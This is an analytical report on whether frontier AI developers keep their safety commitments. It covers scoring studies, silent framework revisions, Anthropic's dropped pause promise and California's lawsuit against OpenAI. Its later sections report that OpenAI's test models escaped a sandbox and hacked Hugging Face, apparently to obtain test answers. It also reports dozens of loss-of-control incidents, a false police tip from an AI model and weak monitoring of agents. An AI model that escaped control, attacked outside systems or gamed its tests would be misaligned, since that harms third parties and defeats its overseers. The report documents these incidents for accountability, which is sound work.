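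Ten out of 16 is a better result than the average White House score, and it fits the prediction that companies keep promises that outsiders can check. But the scoring method alone might produce this pattern. If companies kept all their promises equally well but published evidence for only some, a rater who counts missing evidence as failure would still conclude that they kept those promises more often. Publishing a document is also easy, and the count doesn't cover the harder part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to hold back models that are too risky.

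### What the published frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from SaferAI graded the texts of those 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" earns less than "we will."

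Under one criterion, a framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, for instance as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining such limits. Their frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Companies were weakest at analyzing and evaluating risks, where 10 of the 12 scored below 22%. Almost none committed to looking for dangers they had not already thought of. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

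These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, based on industries with decades of practice. But they calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by promising what a competitor has already promised.

Which company ranks first depends on how the areas are weighted. If risk analysis counted twice as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.2% to 31.6%. Cohere would be far behind both under any plausible weighting. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

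A larger limitation is that companies get credit for having a provision, even a lax one. If the invented company raised its biology threshold from "twice" to "three times," its framework would still contain a measurable threshold, so its score would probably not change. The scores also don't measure conduct. Stelling and colleagues noted that a company could have strong private practices and a thin framework, or a detailed framework that it ignores, and that outsiders can't tell which without independent audits.

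When watchdogs do examine conduct, companies often respond that the rule doesn't apply. The Midas Project accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of departing from their frameworks when they released particular models, and Gallagher reports that each company argued that the relevant requirement didn't cover the release. A scorer would have to decide whether the requirement applied before marking the promise kept or broken.

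### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both companies' documents and their conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public material, test results and a survey of the companies. It organized the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts then graded each company in each area.

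In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 respectively, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling much more capable AI, with a best grade of D+. They did somewhat better on safety frameworks, where grades ranged from B- to F.

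The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier promises to pause unilaterally. But they noted that these four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The same framework could cover more subjects and still promise less about pausing, the most expensive of them.

The index depends more on judgment than the other two studies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades, so two companies could get the same grade for different reasons. The lack of fixed weights matters more because the panel includes people who advocate stricter AI regulation, although that doesn't make their grades wrong.

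The table compares results for companies that appear in at least two of the studies, together with Mistral.

| Company | White House pledge score, end of 2024 | Framework text score, 2025 | Place among nine in the AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | 3 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
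| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43.4% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 9 |

All three studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two despite using different methods, so that result is fairly solid. The middle rankings are less stable. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind when raters look only at framework texts, but lower when they include research and other published evidence. The percentages are hardly comparable across columns. One study checked whether OpenAI had shown some effort on a vague promise, and the other checked whether its framework matched the standards of a nuclear plant, so the 50-point gap between its 2024 and 2025 scores does not show a decline.

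### Scores under binding rules

No published study scores companies' overall compliance with SB 53 or the EU code the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House pledge. This is partly because outsiders don't see the full reports that the AI Office receives, and SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as the advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

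Two 2026 studies come close by examining duties that produce public evidence of compliance. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines a duty in the AI Act itself. Since August 2, 2025, a company that places a new general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it, using a template from the AI Office. By January 12, 2026, an exhaustive search had found only five summaries. Many major providers had released updated models by then, but none of them had published a summary.

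This is a worse record than companies had on most of the voluntary White House commitments, even though this duty is law and the template is only six pages long. Some providers may have believed that an updated model counted as an old one, which has a later deadline. The more obvious explanation is that the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone. A summary of training data can also invite copyright claims, so providers had a reason not to publish one and, for the first year, faced no legal penalty for withholding it. The finding is evidence that making a duty law isn't enough by itself to change conduct. It can't show what companies do when a regulator can punish them, because the count ended almost seven months before enforcement began.

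*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checks whether each company, in its own account of a revision, disclosed what had changed. SB 53 and the EU code both regulate such revisions. Suppose the invented company raises its biology threshold. Zhu classes the change as announced if the company writes in its changelog that it relaxed the threshold, partly announced if it writes only that it revised its thresholds, and silent if it doesn't mention the revision.

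Companies failed to fully announce 64% of material changes and did not announce 30% at all. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them, though companies also added 173 new commitments. Companies did not fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. In one revision, Google DeepMind dropped the example "2x" from a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as sharper.

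Zhu also compared revisions from before and after January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that companies didn't fully announce was 60% before and 67% after. He draws no causal conclusion, and the comparison is too weak to support one because it rests on three revisions before that date and five after, mostly by different companies. Only two companies had revisions in both periods. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. An unannounced change also isn't necessarily a violation, because SB 53 doesn't require a company to list every change.

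The coding is also a weakness, because Anthropic's Claude models did much of it, including on Anthropic's framework, and Zhu was the only human coder. When other Claude models recoded a sample, their codes often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but they showed similar overall rates and the same tendency toward weakening.

### The same company at two levels

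Anthropic maintains both a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote for SB 53, which allows a direct comparison. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.

Anthropic also handles revisions to the two documents differently. For most changes to the voluntary policy, it publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it didn't for the largest rewrite, in February 2026. The compliance framework has an itemized changelog and a promise to justify material changes within 30 days, which closely follows the statute. But Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them, which makes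 revisions to the legally binding framework harder to audit than revisions to the voluntary policy.

This also undermines any attempt to measure SB 53's effect by tracking the voluntary policies. Zhu's before-and-after comparison uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not its statutory framework, so the law could have changed how carefully Anthropic follows the statutory framework without changing the text he coded.

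Scores based on texts may even move in the wrong direction when a commitment becomes enforceable. Suppose a company makes 40 voluntary promises and fulfills 20. When a new law makes its promises binding, it cuts the list to 25 and fulfills them all. Its framework would score lower for coverage, although the company now fulfills five more promises. The company could equally have cut the list to the 20 promises it already fulfilled, in which case the law would have changed only the document. A reader comparing the old and new frameworks couldn't tell whether the company's conduct had changed.

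Rankings across companies also leave the effect of signing the EU code uncertain. Mistral signed the code and came last in the AI Safety Index. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth to fourth. These results are hard to reconcile with a large immediate effect of signing, but the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The index also relies on public documents and voluntary answers, so it might not reflect improvements in a company's confidential reports to the regulator.

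China's filing regime creates the opposite problem. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) largely to China's regulatory environment, although DeepSeek operates under the same rules and received a failing grade. If reviewers give a company credit for the rules it must follow, its grade can't serve as independent evidence that those rules work.

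Existing scores therefore can't establish whether more state involvement changes developers' behavior. They do give reason to doubt that legal status is enough without enforcement, and the training summaries are the best evidence for that. The scores also provide a baseline for later comparison. If the major providers published their summaries soon after August 2, 2026, having ignored the same duty for a year, the timing would suggest that the regulator's new powers prompted them. A similar test of dangerous-capability evaluations or weight security would require the AI Office to release at least anonymized results from the reports it receives.

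## How company policies held up when they became costly

The studies that score companies mostly treat promises that are easy to keep the same as those that are hard to keep. Better evidence on the hard ones comes from a few episodes in 2025 and 2026 in which a developer would have lost time, money or its lead over rivals by keeping a promise.

Such episodes can show whether a particular promise held, but not how often promises hold. Outsiders hear about public disputes and about sacrifices that companies choose to announce, but seldom about safeguards that managers quietly dropped. The episodes also can't show what a law would have changed.

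### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. Anthropic wrote in the original text, which PC Gamer quoted after the change, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

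This promise didn't depend on what rivals did, but it was incomplete. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so nobody could say exactly what the company would have to build before continuing past them.

Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) replaced the general promise with the two narrow promises to delay that depend on competitors. It also contains a weaker promise that if a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a model.

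Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial, didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and the political mood had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the policy's higher levels alone. RAND had described its top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible." Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the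 policy.

Executives gave more weight to competition. One told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. Semafor also quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast."

The difficulty of the higher standards is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic would meet them, but not a reason to continue without them, because the company had promised to pause in that case. The relevant reason not to pause is competition, and in the policy Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen." Anthropic therefore dropped the promise before it had to pause. This fits the prediction that companies rewrite burdensome promises when a rival is close, and it means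 the original promise was never tested.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had technically followed its rules, because the policy had always allowed amendments. But an employee who joined because the company had promised to pause, or a legislator who thought the promise made a law less urgent, had relied on the promise itself, not the amendment clause.

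The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's rivals can make the same argument about their own competitors, and they can now cite Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots already do, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety." In her view, the revision removed less than other critics believed.

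The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of company actions that he found hard to reconcile with its stated mission, including the revised policy and $500 billion in deals for computing power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the revision gave the company necessary flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. If so, almost any promise that would make the company fall behind would defeat its own purpose, and it is hard to say which such promise Anthropic could keep.

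On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February revision. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about whether the company should pause.

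Defenders can point to the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic's new policy requires in exchange. The August 2026 report contained admissions that a company about to sell shares might have preferred to leave out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has headings about agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and about a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behavior. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Such disclosures give critics and regulators information they can use, though they are a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than stopping would be.

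### OpenAI's competitor clause and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI added the clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI publicly disclosed this exception in advance, so anyone relying on the framework could take it into account.

The clause's condition that the change must not meaningfully add to overall risk could be easy to meet. Once a careless company has released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may add little risk, so OpenAI could satisfy the condition just when it is tempted to relax its policy. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard, and the others would only have to stay slightly above it.

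Google's dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about a promise that was much easier to keep. In the 2023 White House pledge, companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering their safety evaluations and limitations. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and opened it to users of its free app within days, but did not publish the first model card, a short summary of the model and its safety tests, until April 16. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release experimental, and that it had already done safety testing. Critics said the card lacked detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them.

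The pledge doesn't say whether an experimental release counts as a release. Google chose the label, so it could in effect choose when the duty to report began. Publishing on time would have delayed the launch by at most 22 days, and Google may simply have needed that long to write the card. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how Google would treat a promise to withhold a dangerous model. But it shows that a company under pressure to launch may delay keeping even an easy promise if the wording is ambiguous.

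California's SB 53 now requires a report no later than the release of a new frontier model. The statute does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as a release, so a developer might still try the same argument, though it would be weak for a free app open to the public.

### Stronger safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. They included tighter security and the use of classifiers, which are smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of these classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and slightly increased how often it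 refused harmless requests.

Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that its policy made safeguards a requirement for launching new models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has said biologists joke about how strict the filters are and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A purely commercial company might also have added some filter to avoid a scandal, and OpenAI introduced comparable biological safeguards two months later. But commercial motives explain less well why Anthropic would keep a filter strict enough to annoy scientists who are paying customers.

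This is probably the clearest case of a policy constraining the company that wrote it, because Anthropic wrote the rule well before it had the model. But eight days before the launch, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against employees who already had access to systems that handle model weights. Anthropic may have been right that no company could yet meet the broader standard, but an outsider who checked only whether the model met ASL-3 at launch would have missed the change.

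The safeguards also worked less well than the company believed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of the risk from known types of weapons, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During the gap, Anthropic had every reason to think it was keeping its promise, and outsiders had no way of knowing otherwise.

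Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable and warned that the burden of higher levels might not be. It kept its ASL-3 commitment, which required extra computing and irritated some customers. Keeping its promise to pause could have meant losing its competitive position, and the company withdrew that promise before the situation arose.

### Mythos and the delays of 2026

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Constantin reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them before then, while Anthropic built stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

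However, none of the four thresholds in version 3.0 of the policy concerns cyberattacks, so none required Anthropic to restrict Mythos's release because of its cyber capabilities. The restriction is evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but only indirect evidence that its written policy constrains it.

Holding a model back can also be good business. A company short of computing power may lose little by serving a few large partners first. Publicity about a model too dangerous to sell attracts customers, and holding the model back reduces the risk of a major attack that could bring lawsuits and hasty regulation. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made costly choices, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some of which were not obvious to the public, compelled it in several cases.

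How much the episode reveals about Anthropic's motives depends on how likely a company without safety motives would have been to do the same. Suppose a company that cares about safety had a 90% chance of restricting Mythos, and one that cares only about profit had a 60% chance. Someone who had thought Anthropic equally likely to be either should now put the chance that it cares about safety at 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If the restriction was so expensive that a profit-seeking company would have chosen it only 20% of the time, that chance rises to about 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). The result therefore depends on the cost, and the main source for the cost is Amodei, who gave it while defending his company.

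According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face.

On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)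 reported that it had paused the general release of new frontier models.

This delay looks like the kind of pause that Anthropic stopped promising in February. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it and described it as holding the company to "a higher standard of safety." The policy may have influenced the decision, since the company had disclosed twenty days earlier that it had met its automated-research threshold. But neither of its promises to delay clearly applied, and Amodei didn't say the policy required the delay.

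Other motives also fit the timing. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so it could afford to wait. In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for rules that would block models whose safety lagged behind their capabilities, and a visible sacrifice made his argument more credible. The statement against Anthropic was also only 12 days old, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to show restraint.

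The size of the sacrifice is uncertain, because Anthropic set the November date itself and outsiders can't tell whether it would have met that date. Moving 100 specialists is easier for employees to confirm and harder to fake.

### Who can check a company's account

METR has done the most detailed outside checks of Anthropic's claims. In May 2026, it reviewed what the company's February Risk Report said about automated research (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR found the survey too small and too coarse to provide much evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

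The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

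If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reason will weaken with each more capable model. Anthropic would then need better safeguards or a delay, and its policy leaves most of that choice to the company.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. For a later study of how much AI was speeding up its research, it gave METR much more access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, which were better informed but harder for the public to check.

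Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits. She argues that companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and still not know whether those tests would detect the danger.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can speak to them freely. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

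The researchers give a different account, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

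Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing work the company had assigned them, and OpenAI has not said publicly what they disclosed. Whatever the reason, colleagues who deal with evaluators now have cause to share less with them, which the researchers said they feared. SB 53 offers such employees limited help, because its whistleblower protections don't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

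## State power used against frontier developers in 2026

Outside evaluators and employees can expose a broken promise, but only officials can fine a developer, demand its records or take its model off the market. In 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, the European AI Office gained the power to fine developers in August, and California sued OpenAI in November after its models attacked another company during testing. California's lawsuit comes closest to enforcing a safety commitment, although it relies on much older laws than SB 53.

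### The first allegation under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework links that level to safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

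OpenAI denied violating California's AI safety law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

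The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

A company that can interpret its own framework may not need to amend it. The hypothetical company could leave "twice" in its biology threshold and explain on release day that it had always meant twice the performance of novices with expert tutors. It could call this a clarification and argue that it had changed nothing and so owed no justification under SB 53. OpenAI at least published its reading with the model.

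A court would have to decide how leniently to read an unclear rule that the company wrote itself. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state, but they also tend to read unclear penal rules in the defendant's favor, which would help OpenAI. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Even a clear win might have brought the state only $1 million if a court counted the release as a single violation.

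### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

Five months later, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing for cyber capabilities. On July 21 it announced that they had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nolan (2026) identified the models as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased system. They were apparently trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

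About 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of its service. It also said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

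The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in rules that focus on releases. Delaying a launch protects the public from misuse by a model's customers, but the models that carried out this attack were working for their developer, and one was not yet for sale.

OpenAI began making changes before California announced a formal investigation. In an August 26 report, it described more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

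The later lawsuit can't have directly caused these changes, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. The incident also gave OpenAI strong reasons to improve its testing, because the same agents had compromised parts of its research systems and it had to reassure customers who might wonder whether its agents would attack them next. OpenAI may have asked for a stronger law because it had changed its mind about the danger, or because it preferred to help shape a law that looked likely anyway, especially one that would also bind its rivals.

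### Whether the promised halt applied

After the attack, several safety experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which the company had promised to halt development.

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

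Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, because they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough for the first definition. One attack is also weak evidence that a model could do the same across many systems. The second definition seems to fit better, since nobody had planned the attack for the agents. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy wasn't new or that the systems the agents broke into weren't well protected.

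When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI didn't answer directly, but said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report. Calvin also asked whether the company planned to have Critical-level safeguards before going further. Under a company policy, nobody outside OpenAI could require it to answer him.

The halt might have been short because, as worded, it ends when OpenAI has *specified* the necessary standards, which a company could do in a document within weeks. The framework separately requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and these would probably be more burdensome. In August OpenAI treated a later model, Astra, as possibly Critical, but that doesn't show how it should have classified the models in July.

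The attack also revived the February argument about long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the models in the July attack clearly had it, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI could have been right about the earlier model and still have owed the safeguards for the later ones. Critics had a clearer test to apply in July because of the interpretation OpenAI had offered in February to show that it had kept its promise.

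### California investigates and sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. His department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

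California Attorney General Bonta makes two main accusations against OpenAI in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that it endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw these tests.

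He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." This resembles a claim that the company broke its safety framework, but he uses it here to support a case about deception and danger. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and then learned of a two-day attack from the victim, the state can compare a specific promise with what happened. OpenAI could more easily defend broader assurances, such as a claim to have "robust" monitoring, as opinion or aspiration.

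According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and the count doesn't show how many put anyone outside the company at risk.

Bonta says he still doesn't have the details he needs to judge this. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Johnson (2026) describes this in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the investigation. A company facing a lawsuit has an ordinary reason to hand over no more than it must, so a regulator's power to punish may also make it harder to get candid answers.

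OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

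Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. Four nonprofits named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nonprofits cite incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. According to Johnson, METR had told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

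But the fact that other developers have the same problem isn't a defense to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. Prosecutors also have to choose whom to sue first, and OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company for days. A stronger objection would be that California penalized the company that disclosed the most and left alone rivals that disclosed less. The gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 weakens that objection, though no judge has tested the state's figures yet.

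### Why the state's case does not depend on SB 53

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, as legal bases for the lawsuit. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, although SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

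SB 53 could still enter the case. California courts allow plaintiffs to base Unfair Competition Law claims on violations of other statutes, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI competed unlawfully by breaking SB 53. He could also bring a separate claim later. But his main theories don't depend on SB 53.

One likely reason is that SB 53 covers the attack poorly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047 and signed a narrower law that did not cover the incident. According to Pho, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers this a mistake. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody. The provision on models that deceive their developers requires no injury, but the state would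 have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

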